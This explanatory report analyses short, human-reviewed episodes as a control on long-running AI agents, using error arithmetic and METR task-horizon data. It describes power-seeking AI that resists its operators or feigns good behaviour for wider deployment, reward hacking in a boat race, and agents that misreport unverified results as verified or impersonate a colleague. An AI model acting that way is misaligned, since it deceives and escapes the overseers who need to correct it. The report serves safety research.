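# Breaking long AI tasks into short, supervised episodes: what it protects against and what it costs in usefulness

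## The proposal and the problem it addresses

An AI agent is a software system that carries out a task over many steps, choosing each next step itself. Its operators can give it a large task, leave it alone and collect the result days later. Or they can divide the work into episodes, which are stretches of work the agent does without a person stepping in. Between episodes, the agent stops at a checkpoint until a person has reviewed its work.

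Proponents of short episodes argue that an AI system has less room to pursue a long, unseen plan if people regularly stop and review it. The main objection is that human reviewers are slow and expensive compared with the system, and that each stop can delay the agent and sometimes make it lose track of the task. Whether the limit is worthwhile depends on how much of the agent's usefulness it preserves and how much danger it removes.

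### Agents and long tasks

There is no single agreed definition of an agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), written by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations deploying agents, lists their common features as some independent planning, decision-making and action over multiple steps towards a goal that the user sets. Most such agents are built around a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that interprets instructions and produces the next action. A memory holds information from earlier work, and tools let the model write files, change databases or make payments. IMDA separates an agent's action-space, which is everything its tools and permissions allow it to do, from its autonomy, which is how far it decides its own course. A checkpoint reduces autonomy but does not change the action-space, so an agent with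 permission to delete a database still has that permission during an episode.

A long task here means one that would take a skilled person a long time. The usual measure comes from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an ongoing series of measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then estimates the task duration, in human time, at which a given agent succeeds half the time. That duration describes how hard the task is rather than how long the agent works, since the agent is typically several times faster than the person on the tasks it completes.

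METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task, because many workers could do them in parallel. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows the earlier attempts. Dividing work into short episodes should therefore do little harm when the pieces are independent, but it may do a lot when later steps depend on earlier ones.

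The newest measurements are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to a news report on them, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), the leading models can finish tasks that take a human expert about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models still do worse than people on work that requires judgment and has no checkable answer. METR also warns that its test tasks are cleaner than most real jobs, which involve other people and measures of success that no program can score.

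This report uses one invented example of such a task throughout. A company wants to move its customer records from an old database to a new one with a different structure. The migration has 240 steps, each of which would take a skilled person ten minutes, for a total of 40 hours. A step might be matching an old field to a new one, writing a script that converts a batch of records, or rewriting a query in the billing software. Later steps depend on earlier ones, so if the agent misreads a column of dates near the beginning, every script that uses the column will contain the same mistake. Some steps near the end, such as deleting the old database, are hard to undo.

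### The same migration under three regimes

With review only at the end, the agent works through all 240 steps before an engineer inspects the new database, perhaps with a log of what the agent did. IMDA describes a similar arrangement in which the agent operates and the human observes. The agent needs no approval while it works, though people may audit its actions afterwards.

With review at checkpoints, the agent stops after a set number of steps, called the review interval. The engineer reads the scripts, runs some tests, and perhaps asks what the agent plans to do next, then lets it continue or sends it back.

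If the engineer reviews every step, nothing takes effect until they approve it, and the agent is closer to an assistant that drafts actions for a person to carry out. IMDA considers continuous human oversight of all agent work impractical at scale, and asks organisations to define significant checkpoints instead.

The checkpoints in that official guidance, though, depend mostly on the kind of action and much less on the amount of work done. An agent might need approval before it writes to a database or makes a payment above a certain sum. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, one of the guidance's case studies, can read files freely but by default needs the user's approval to edit them, and that approval lasts only for the session. Such a rule protects well against a single drastic act, but less well against a plan made of steps that each look harmless, which a person may notice only by reviewing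 many steps together. A fixed review interval has the opposite weakness, since the agent may delete the old database in the middle of an episode. Operators can combine the two, and probably should for the migration.

### The worry about power

Ordinary mistakes are reason enough to check an agent's work. The claim that short episodes also guard against a worse danger, AI systems seeking power over people, rests on an argument that Carlsmith (2021), then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, set out in detail in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* The argument concerns systems with three properties. They have advanced capability, meaning they outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They engage in agentic planning, meaning they use a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. And they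 have strategic awareness, meaning this model represents fairly accurately what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people. The Go-playing program AlphaGo plans, but it models only the game. A strategically aware system could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it tried to stop people from switching it off.

An AI system with faulty objectives does not necessarily threaten everyone. Carlsmith imagines a system in charge of an electrical grid that, during certain storms, sends electricity only to town A, although its designers meant it to supply town B as well. That may do serious harm, but only within what the grid controls. The harm could spread further if the system hacks into other computers to improve its calculations, or resists when its operators try to take the grid back. Power-seeking misalignment is the tendency to gain or keep power in ways the designers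 did not intend, because doing so serves the system's objectives. The central hypothesis is that strategically aware planners with faulty objectives will have this tendency by default, since power helps with almost any objective and such planners can recognise this.

The evidence in 2021 was limited. Carlsmith cites an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide and seek. The agents learned to seize and lock the blocks and ramps in their arena, although their rewards depended only on who saw whom. He acknowledges that it is unclear how much planning this involved, and that nobody was trying to discourage the behaviour. He also treats the hypothesis as an empirical claim that could be false. Training selects against visible attempts to gain power, and it might produce systems that plan well but never consider such attempts. He doubts that this would be easy,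 because the system would have to understand the uses of power and consistently disregard them. In April 2021, he estimated a chance of about 5 percent that power-seeking systems would permanently disempower humanity by 2070, and called the figure subjective and highly unstable. By May 2022, his estimate was more than 10 percent.

### Three levers, and where short horizons fit

Carlsmith sorts the possible countermeasures by what they act on: the system's objectives, its capabilities or its circumstances.

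Developers today shape AI systems' objectives mainly through training signals, which are imperfect stand-ins for what people want. One system, rewarded in a boat race for hitting green blocks along the course, learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Even a perfect signal may not be enough. If every maze in training has a green arrow at the exit, the system may learn to look for green arrows and keep doing so when the exit is elsewhere.

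Controlling capabilities can mean keeping a system narrow, so that it is good at one kind of research but has no skill at hacking or military strategy. It can also mean limiting what the system picks up while it works, which Carlsmith expects to be difficult with systems that learn on the job and remember previous events.

A system's circumstances are the options open to it and its incentives to choose among them. A comparable case is a contractor who cares about his own income but not his client's. The client pays him for the work, keeps him away from the company bank account and relies on the law to deter theft. This works only as long as the contractor is not too good at breaking into accounts or avoiding detection.

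Carlsmith calls an objective myopic if it concerns only the near future, and gives two reasons why such objectives should be safer. A system with a long horizon has more time to gain and use power that people have not offered it. A long horizon also makes temporary sacrifices worthwhile, such as behaving well for months to win wider deployment. A myopic planner has less reason to deceive people or gather resources when the benefits would come only later. Carlsmith cautions that a very capable system can do a lot of harm in a short time, so the span that counts as safe may shrink as systems improve.

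He thinks myopia "might well help", but he sees two problems with relying on it. First, people and institutions have long-term aims and will want to automate long-term work, such as running factories or managing scientific experiments. Myopic systems could do parts of that work with people in between, but competition would push towards automating the whole. Second, training on tasks with many sequential steps seems likely to produce long-term objectives, whether or not anyone wants them. However, he notes that myopia is a fairly coarse property, and so may be easier to instil and check for than most.

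### What "short" can mean

An objective that extends a few hours ahead differs from a run that lasts a few hours, and confusing the two muddles the case for short episodes. The word "short" can refer to at least three properties.

Checkpoints directly shorten an AI system's runs in use. In Carlsmith's scheme, they act on the system's circumstances by limiting what it can do between inspections and raising the chance that somebody notices. They don't change the objectives it has from training, so an agent that operators stop every two hours may still have objectives that reach a year ahead.

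Whether the system has a short memory depends on what happens after the checkpoint. After a pause, the same system continues with its full working context, including whatever it has read, tried and concluded. After a reset, a fresh instance continues with only the handover, which is the notes, files and instructions that pass from one episode to the next. A reset limits the system's capabilities by removing information it had, some of which is useful. If the agent in the migration has spent a long time finding out why certain customer numbers appear twice, the next instance has to find out again unless the handover contains the answer.

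Short training episodes are meant to shape the system's objectives. Developers would reward the system over brief stretches of work, hoping that it never acquires aims that extend beyond them. The extreme form is myopic training, which rewards each step by itself, regardless of its later consequences.

A system can easily have some of these properties without the others. A developer may train a model on tasks that last many hours, and a customer may then run it in half-hour stretches with a pause after each. That agent has short runs but a long memory and a long training history, so arguments for the safety of myopic objectives barely apply to it. Short runs also leave room for planning. An agent can plan a great deal in two hours, and Carlsmith's definition covers planners that have an objective only once somebody gives them a task. A system that is short in every respect would come close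 to the bounded services that the engineer Eric Drexler has proposed as an alternative to open-ended agents.

### The price, and how to state it

Carlsmith expects that doing without planning informed by a broad picture of the world would reduce the risk, but would also "substantially curtail the ways in which AI can be useful". Many of the tasks people care about, from selling a product to running an experiment, seem to need such planning. He adds that predictions about which abilities a task needs have a poor record, since AI systems often manage a task without the abilities humans use for it.

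Checkpoints are a milder restriction because they leave the planning in place and add human oversight. He thinks human oversight of parts of the work may well be a useful check, but he also expects humans, who are slower and less sophisticated, to hold the work back more as the systems improve. He remarks in a footnote that a person who doesn't meaningfully constrain the process might as well be a machine. A checkpoint staffed that way would cost money without protecting anyone. In a later essay, *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, he adds that oversight may be too expensive to apply to enough actions and too slow to respond to what it finds. He considers limits on a system's options most promising for earlier systems that are not yet superintelligent.

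The price matters for safety too, since operators under competitive pressure are likely to drop a safeguard that costs them too much. It therefore helps to have a measure. The usefulness cost is the share of the value of unsupervised work that disappears when operators impose short episodes and reviews:

usefulness cost = 1 − (net value with checkpoints ÷ net value without checkpoints)

Usefulness is measured here by net value, which is what the finished work is worth minus everything spent on it, including computing, reviewers' hours, delay and the repair of faults that surface later. If an agent left alone produces a net value of 100 and the same agent with checkpoints produces 80, the checkpoints reduce usefulness by 20 percent. If it produces 110 with checkpoints, they increase usefulness by 10 percent.

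The figure could well be negative, because reviews save work as well as add it. If an engineer spends some time reading the agent's work early in the migration and notices that it has misread the date column, the company avoids all the scripts that would have relied on that mistake. When the savings exceed the time and money that the reviews take, the checkpoints are worthwhile even without counting any protection against power-seeking.

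The formula works only if the unsupervised agent has a positive net value. If the agent does more harm than good, one has to compare the two net values directly. Net value also excludes the danger of power-seeking misalignment. If it were included, a limit could seem to sacrifice little usefulness merely because it was safe, and it would be unclear how much usefulness had been given up for how much protection.

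## How errors build up in a long run and what a check changes

An agent that rarely makes mistakes can still fail most long tasks, because each dependent step is another chance to make one. Checkpoints help if the reviewer notices an error and the agent can return to a point before it. A simple calculation shows how much they could help in the migration. It relies on strong assumptions, and most of the research on long runs concerns at least one of them.

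### The arithmetic of the migration

The fault rate is the chance that a given step goes wrong when all earlier steps were right. If this rate, f, is the same at every step, and a single wrong step spoils the result, then

chance of success over n steps = (1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose the agent in the migration has a fault rate of 0.5 percent per step. It completes 24 steps, which is four hours of work for a person, without a fault about 89 percent of the time. It completes all 240 steps only about 30 percent of the time, since 0.995²⁴⁰ is roughly 0.30. Small differences in the fault rate matter a lot over 240 steps. At 0.1 percent the agent would succeed 79 percent of the time, and at 1 percent only 9 percent. To succeed in 99 migrations out of 100 without help, it would need a fault rate of no more than about one in 24,000 steps.

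Now suppose an engineer reviews the work after every 24 steps. That makes ten checkpoints, the last just before the company accepts the new database. If the engineer finds a fault, the agent discards the episode and redoes it. The engineer catches 70 percent of faulty episodes and never rejects a sound one.

Out of 1,000 attempts at an episode, about 887 are sound and pass. The other 113 contain a fault, and the engineer sends back 79 of them and lets 34 through. So the engineer accepts 921 episodes, of which 887, or 96.3 percent, are sound. The migration succeeds only if all ten accepted episodes are sound, and 0.963¹⁰ is about 0.69. The ten checkpoints have raised the chance of success from 30 to 69 percent. In general, if s is the chance that an episode is sound and c is the share of faulty episodes that the reviewer catches, then

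chance that an accepted episode is sound = s ÷ (s + (1 − s)(1 − c))

If the reviewer catches every error, c is 1 and the whole expression equals 1. The migration then always succeeds eventually, although the agent may have to redo some episodes several times.

More frequent checks would add very little here. If the engineer reviewed every step but still caught only 70 percent of faults, the chance of success would rise only from 69 to 70 percent. Fewer checks would mostly add work. With one review at the end and a complete restart after each rejection, the agent would deliver a sound database 59 percent of the time and need about 470 steps on average, compared with about 261 with ten checkpoints. In this calculation, the reviewer's accuracy largely determines whether the result is sound, and the checkpoints limit how much work has to be redone. The best spacing also depends on how much effort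 each review takes.

The calculation assumes that faults are independent and equally likely at every step, that the agent never repairs one unprompted, and that a second attempt at an episode is as likely to succeed as the first. It also assumes that the engineer never rejects a sound episode and that discarding an episode puts everything back as it was. If the engineer rejected one sound episode in ten, the chance of success would fall from 69 to about 66 percent, because the agent would have to redo more work and each repeat could introduce a fault that the engineer misses. An agent that repairs its own faults would do better alone than the formula predicts, while one that repeats its mistakes would gain less from a second attempt.

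### Does an agent have a half-life?

The philosopher Toby Ord tested the constant rate against METR's data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). The data came from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), in which Kwa, West and colleagues ran 12 leading models from 2019 to 2025 on 170 tasks of different lengths and fitted an S-shaped curve to each model's success rate. Ord found that a simpler curve fits about as well overall. It assumes a constant chance of failure for each minute that a person would need for the task, so a model's success rate falls exponentially as tasks get longer.

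On this account, an agent's half-life is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50 percent chance of completing Monday's work has a 25 percent chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The agent in the migration has a half-life of about 138 steps, or 23 hours of human work. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which must succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

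The account also lets us estimate how short a task must be for an agent to do it reliably. An agent should reach 80 percent success on tasks about a third as long as its half-life, and 99 percent on tasks about a seventieth as long. If the best models now have a half-life of about a working week, as Faisal's report suggests, they should reach 99 percent only on tasks that take a person about 35 minutes or less.

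People's success rate fell more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate would predict. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant failure rate implies about 6 percent success at twelve hours, but they still succeeded more than 20 percent of the time. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting failed subtasks. He also noted that the data pooled people of different ability, which would produce the same slower decline.

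Ord had called the constant rate a default that further analysis might overturn, and within a year he thought it had. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for describing how risk changes over a lifetime:

chance of success = 0.5^((t ÷ h)^κ)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and κ (kappa) describes how the fault rate changes during the task. The rate is constant when κ is 1, falls when κ is below 1, and rises when it is above 1. Hamilton estimated κ to be below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and 0.37 for people. In February 2026, Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* because it held for every model.

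If an agent's failure rate falls during a task, it does better on long tasks than a constant rate would predict, but worse on short ones. With κ at 0.6, an agent facing a task twice as long as its half-success length succeeds 35 percent of the time instead of 25. On a task a tenth as long as its half-success length, it succeeds 84 percent of the time instead of 93. For an agent that completes week-long work tasks half the time, the length at which it reaches 99 percent drops from 35 minutes to about two. This difference matters to anyone hoping to make an agent dependable by giving it small pieces of work, but the data don't show which curve is right. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and METR's curve for another seven, although the two differ enormously at high reliability. Ord concluded that estimates of 99 percent reliability are "deeply uncertain".

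### A falling rate, or a mixture of tasks?

METR's tasks differ in difficulty as well as length, which can make a constant fault rate look like a falling one. Suppose half of all tasks have a fault rate of 1 percent per step and the other half 10 percent. The average rate over the first step is 5.5 percent. After 20 steps, most of the runs that are still correct are on the easy tasks, and the average rate among them all is only about 2.2 percent, even though the rate within each task has not changed. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) has since proved that when METR's curve declines gently enough to suggest a falling rate, the rate within each task could be falling, constant or rising.

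Repeated runs of the same task provide more information. If an agent usually either solves a task every time or fails it every time, the tasks must differ a lot, and that difference accounts for much of the apparent fall. Zhao reanalysed METR's data using repeated runs and found no sign of a falling rate in any of the main analyses. The results pointed to a rising rate for the five best models in the older of METR's two data sets, and for three of the five models in the newer set that allowed the strictest version of the test.

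But a weakness of this reanalysis is that it assumes the opening steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested that assumption with a task in which a program can check every step. The model receives a starting number and two lists, and at each step it multiplies the current number by an entry from one list and adds an entry from the other. The 24-step version is identical to the first half of the 48-step version. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted 100 such problems eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, and in 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48.

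The same thing happened in three further experiments on new problems. In one of them, the failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8 percent when those steps came last and 13.4 percent when 24 more followed. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, lengthening the task from 48 to 96 steps lowered success on the first 48 by about 31 percentage points. The longer lists in the prompt explained most of the loss for the first model and about half for gpt-oss-20b. For the first model, they added only 144 tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

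On at least some problems, errors also came faster in the second half of a long run than in the first. In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B completed all 48 steps about 50 percentage points less often than expected from its results on the first 24 if its error rate had stayed constant.

One possible reason is that a model's own errors lead it into more errors. In 2025, Akshit Sinha and colleagues reported in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that language models err more often when their input contains their own earlier mistakes. They found that larger models were no less prone to this, but models that reason at length before answering largely avoided it. Zhao's two models do reason before answering, so their decline probably has another main cause. Either way, faults would not be independent, and a long run would go worse than the formula predicts.

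Zhao's most useful result for checkpoints comes from restarting a task halfway. When Qwen3-8B received steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value at step 24, its failure rate returned to that of a short task. This is like resetting after a perfect review, since someone has to know the correct value at the halfway point. The experiment does not show whether the improvement came from the shorter lists or from the absence of the model's earlier reasoning.

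### Why it matters for pauses and resets

If the fault rate falls during a run because the agent comes to understand the task, a fresh instance loses that advantage. But a fresh instance avoids the problem of a rate that rises because the context fills up with long inputs and old mistakes. The table shows the results for the migration in each case. In every row, the agent has an even chance of completing 138 steps, the engineer catches 70 percent of faulty episodes, the handover loses nothing, and a redone episode has the same fault rate as the first attempt.

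| Fault rate during a run | No checkpoints | Ten checkpoints with pauses | Ten checkpoints with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls (κ = 0.6) | 38% | 74% | 45% |
| Constant (κ = 1) | 30% | 69% | 69% |
| Rises (κ = 1.5) | 20% | 60% | 86% |

With a falling rate, resets would cancel most of the benefit of the reviews, because the agent would go through its riskiest period ten times. With a rising rate, resets would be much better than pauses. Zhao's experiments favour resets, and they are the stronger evidence because they compare identical steps. But they involve two small models doing arithmetic from a list, where a single number contains everything the next instance needs. An engineer three days into a migration knows far more than a single number could hold, and the same is presumably true of an agent. Pauses are the safer choice for now, because they help substantially in all three rows.

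### How firm the measurements are

Much of this argument relies on METR's measure of task length, known as the time horizon, and its data for long tasks are thin. *Time Horizon 1.1*, the version from January 2026, has 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more. METR measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. It put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model in that release, at 320 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 170 to 729.

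The choice of curve also adds uncertainty. In a March note, METR (2026) calculated that other reasonable curves would lower the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 35 percent and raise their 80 percent horizons by up to 100 percent. The change to the 80 percent horizon matters more for short episodes, because operators will want a length at which the agent usually succeeds.

The speed of progress is easier to establish than the horizons themselves. Horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and about every 131 days among models released since 2023. In their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues found a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months, which continues that acceleration. ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human times in a pseudonymous reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent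 in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. So a figure such as "a working week" is rough, and it will probably be out of date within months.

The November update also covers work that no program can score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The report links this weakness to training, which works best where success is easy to check and less well where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. The agent most needs a second opinion on such work, but checkpoint review is harder there because the reviewer has no test to run either and must rely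 on judgment.

The most thorough criticism of the measure comes from the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026). In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, they reanalysed METR's 228 tasks with 26 models and estimated how difficult each task is for an AI system. They do not dispute the exponential growth, but they found that difficulty hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks and rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. This also suggests that operators may gain little reliability by cutting half-hour episodes into three-minute ones. Nguyen and Fithian add that nobody can assume the relationship between length and difficulty will hold for tasks longer than those METR has so far.

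Another of their results suggests that repeated attempts are not independent. When a model tried the same METR task several times, all its attempts ended the same way in 83 percent of cases, compared with about 60 percent expected from independent attempts. An agent that failed an episode because it misread a date format will quite likely misread it again. In the extreme case, the agent repeats every mistake and the engineer only says "redo this". Each faulty episode then comes back with the same fault until the engineer misses it, so the ten checkpoints leave the chance of success at 30 percent. If the engineer corrects each fault they find, the chance is about 71 percent. A review is therefore much more useful when the reviewer explains what was wrong.

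METR's tasks cannot measure how much reviews help in practice, because none of them involves repeated exchanges with a person (METR, 2026). The horizon describes an agent working alone, so the value of supervised work has to be estimated from other evidence, such as success rates in real use.

### Where faults begin, and what a rollback can repair

The last assumption was that discarding an episode puts everything back as it was. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs from two public collections, in which teams of agents answered questions or wrote software. A separate instance of Claude, Anthropic's language model, read each run in full and recorded where the fault began, whether anything in the run contradicted it, and what might have stopped it.

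The team has not yet compared these labels with a full set of human labels, so the exact shares could change. In the original collection, a person had marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs. Claude placed the origin of the error within one step of that mistake in 59 percent of those runs. When the two differed, Claude usually chose an earlier step, typically because the plan already contained the wrong assumption that the agent later acted on.

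In those 88 runs, the fault began at a median of 18 percent of the way through, and a median of 67 percent of the run then passed before the failure was visible. Under the constant rate in the migration example, the first fault in a failed run would fall at a median of about 36 percent. The lower observed figure could mean that agents are most at risk near the start, which would support Hamilton's curve. But failed runs often continue in loops long after the fault, and this alone makes the fault look early. Under either explanation, an earlier review reduces the work that has to be repeated. If the agent misreads the date column at step 43, a review at step 48 means repeating 24 steps, while a review at the end may mean repeating nearly 200.

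In 68 of the 95 runs (72 percent), the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, so reviewers would also have had something to find. The agents acted on that evidence in only seven runs. In 19, an agent mentioned the evidence and carried on regardless. One checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. A problem was flagged in 29 runs, but no response in any run fully removed the mistaken belief or plan. Typically the agents changed their next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, then ran into the same problem in a different way.

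Wang and colleagues also asked which safeguards would have caught each fault. By Claude's assessment, an independent judge who read the neglected evidence would have caught the fault in 74 percent of runs, and human review would have caught it in 33 percent. These figures are opinions based on records of the runs, since nobody ran the agents again with the safeguards in place. Still, they suggest that a reviewer who looks only at an episode's finished output will miss many faults that are visible in the log.

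Rolling the agent back to its state just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so a restored agent would have made the same mistake again. Suppose the company's instructions for the migration say to drop customers who have bought nothing for three years, although the accounts department needs their records. Each time the engineer returns the agent to step 48, it will drop those customers again until somebody changes the instructions. In a few of the remaining runs, the error had already spread to material that several agents shared, which restoring a single agent does not correct.

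A rollback also does not undo changes the agent has made to outside systems. None of the 95 runs made such a change, so this point rests on argument and on examples from elsewhere. In one, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. Instead, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and waited for a reply until the run ended. Restoring the agent's memory would not have restored the account name. Restoring memory can even cause new errors, because an agent that has lost the record of a payment may pay again. Ordinary software prevents this by giving each request a fixed identifier, so that the receiving system recognises a duplicate. A language model rewrites the request each time, and the second version may differ enough for the system to treat it as new.

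The engineer still has to approve steps like deleting the old database or emailing customers their balances before the agent takes them, because a rollback cannot undo their effects.

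## How often to check

An engineer who approves each irreversible step still has to decide how often to review the rest of the agent's work. Frequent reviews take up the engineer's time, but if reviews are too far apart, the agent can build a lot of work on top of a mistake. When accidents are the only concern, simple arithmetic gives the interval that minimizes the total time spent reviewing and redoing work. That interval gets longer as agents improve, which conflicts with keeping episodes short to protect against hidden plans.

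### The cheapest interval

Let C be the effort one review takes, measured in steps of the agent's work, so C = 2 means a review takes as much effort as two steps. Let L be the number of steps between reviews and f the fault rate. Reviews then add an average of C/L to the effort per step.

Faults also add work. Suppose the engineer finds each fault at the next checkpoint, and the agent redoes everything from the faulty step onward. A fault is about equally likely to fall anywhere in the interval, so it wastes half an interval of work on average. With f faults per step, this adds fL/2 per step.

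overhead per step ≈ C/L + fL/2

A longer interval makes the first term smaller and the second larger. Multiplied together, the two terms always equal Cf/2, whatever L is, and two numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. Setting them equal gives

L = √(2C/f)

and an overhead of √(2Cf).

In the migration, f is 0.5 percent. If C is 2, the best interval is about 28 steps and the overhead is 14 percent, half from reviews and half from redone work. The ten checkpoints in the earlier example, 24 steps apart, have almost exactly the same overhead. Halving or doubling the best interval raises the overhead only from 14 to 18 percent, so an operator can misjudge the fault rate by a factor of four without adding much overhead. This tolerance is useful because the measurements are so uncertain.

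The formula comes from the computer rooms of the 1970s, where long jobs often crashed before they finished. Operators saved a copy of a job's state at intervals so that they could restart from the last copy. Computer scientists call this copy a checkpoint, though it involves no human review. Young (1974) showed in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* that the best interval is about √(2 × time to save × average time between failures). At one IBM installation, failures came about 14.7 hours apart and saving took 15 seconds, so the best interval was about 21 minutes. Researchers and practitioners have used the result ever since, according to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024).

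Young assumed that failures occur at random, but he admitted that in practice they come in bunches, since people often believe they have removed a cause when they have not. An agent can likewise misread a date format again after a vague correction. Young also assumed that operators notice a failure immediately. This is true of a crash, but they may not notice a misread column until the next review.

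### Faults that stay hidden until the review

Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, studied errors that silently corrupt a supercomputer's data. They found that when an error is discovered late, it wastes more computing time but doesn't change the best interval between saved copies, as long as operators can trace the error to its origin and still have a copy from before it.

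If the engineer knows that something in the episode is wrong but not where, the agent has to redo the whole episode, so each fault means redoing L steps instead of L/2. The best interval then falls to about √(C/f), or 20 steps in the migration, and the overhead rises from 14 to about 20 percent.

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, worked out the exact formula for agents that redo whole episodes and tested it on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model worked through chains of 16 arithmetic steps and got about 5 percent of steps wrong, while a program checked each stretch perfectly. The team counted each check as 1, 4 or 16 model calls and predicted that, of the intervals they tried, checking every 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively would use the fewest calls in total. The measurements agreed in all three cases. Error rates varied sharply from one point in a chain to another,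 which the theory doesn't allow for, so the formula seems to work even when its assumptions don't fully hold. The experiment is weak evidence about human reviewers, who are neither perfect nor available at a fixed price.

Pinpointing a fault helps only if the agent can return to a copy saved just before it. Companies can usually save copies much more often than they can review the work. In one of Aupy and colleagues' examples, a save took 6 seconds and a check took 100, and the pattern with the lowest overhead had three saves for each check. The migration agent could save the new database after every script with almost no overhead, while the engineer still checked only every 28 steps.

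C should include only the parts of a review that do not depend on how much work there is to read. These are the time the engineer needs to remember what the project is about, run the standard tests and write a reply, and the losses from any delay. Reading takes longer when the agent has done more, so the reading time per step is roughly the same at any interval. Zhao and colleagues point out that if reviews involved only reading, it would be best to review every step. Longer intervals help because they spread the fixed parts of a review over more steps.

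### Better agents and cheaper agents

Suppose a new model makes a tenth as many mistakes, so f falls to 0.05 percent. The best interval grows to about 89 steps and the overhead falls to 4.5 percent. Because the interval depends on the square root of f, cutting mistakes tenfold makes it only about three times longer.

If the company keeps its old rule of 28 steps, the overhead is 7.8 percent. Nearly all of that goes to reviews of episodes without a fault, because only about one episode in 70 now contains one. A stricter rule of 6 steps would raise the overhead to about 33 percent, and the engineer would do more than 300 reviews for each faulty episode.

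Two steps is also a low estimate of what an engineer's review costs, and the cost in steps rises as the agent's work gets cheaper. If a step cost a hundredth as much and the engineer's pay stayed the same, a review would cost as much as 200 steps. At the original fault rate, the formula would then give an interval of 283 steps, which is longer than the whole migration, and an overhead of 141 percent.

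These figures are a rough guide, because the formula assumes that faults are rare within an interval, and a 283-step interval would contain more than one on average. Calculated exactly, the best interval is about 230 steps if the agent redoes work from the fault onwards, and about 123 if it redoes whole episodes. Either way, the engineer would check the migration once or twice, including the final review.

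Human review also limits how much the company saves by using the cheaper agent. If the engineer checks at the best interval and the agent redoes work only from the fault onwards, the finished work becomes about 36 times cheaper instead of 100 times. If the engineer still checks every 28 steps, it becomes about 13 times cheaper, and reviews make up almost nine-tenths of the bill.

Such overheads can look worse than they are because they are measured against the cost of the agent's work, not its value. If the migration is worth ten times what the agent's work costs, a 14 percent overhead reduces the net value by less than 2 percent. The company that keeps the 28-step rule also pays no more for reviews than before, but it misses much of the saving.

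### A schedule based on how people check

The square-root formula treats a review as a single lump of cost. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, divided it into parts after watching eight people supervise commercial agents on five tasks, such as planning a trip and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. Most of them dealt with errors in the same order:

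1. Confirm: the person compares the latest result with what they expected.
2. Diagnose: if it looks wrong, they return to the last point they know to be right and inspect each later step until they reach the first wrong one.
3. Correct: they tell the agent what to do differently at that step.
4. Redo: the agent repeats that step and everything after it.

The model finds the timetable of checks that takes the least time on average. Let i be the last step that the person knows to be right, and j the step after which they will check next. T(i, j) is the expected time still needed for checks and repairs, and T*(i) is the same time if all later checks are in the best places. Then T(i, j) is the sum of three parts:

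- the time to confirm the result after step j;
- the chance that steps i + 1 to j are all right, multiplied by T*(j);
- for each step m from i + 1 to j, the chance that m is the first wrong step, multiplied by the time to diagnose steps i + 1 to m, correct step m, redo steps m to j, and then finish from m − 1, which takes T*(m − 1).

The last part goes back to m − 1 because the person has not yet verified anything the agent did after that point, including the repair.

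Since each value depends on values for later starting points, a program can solve the problem backwards using dynamic programming. There is always a check after the final step. The program first calculates the expected time with one step left, then with two steps left, and so on. At each point it tries every place for the next check and records the best one. When it reaches the beginning, it has a complete timetable that also covers what to do after a repair.

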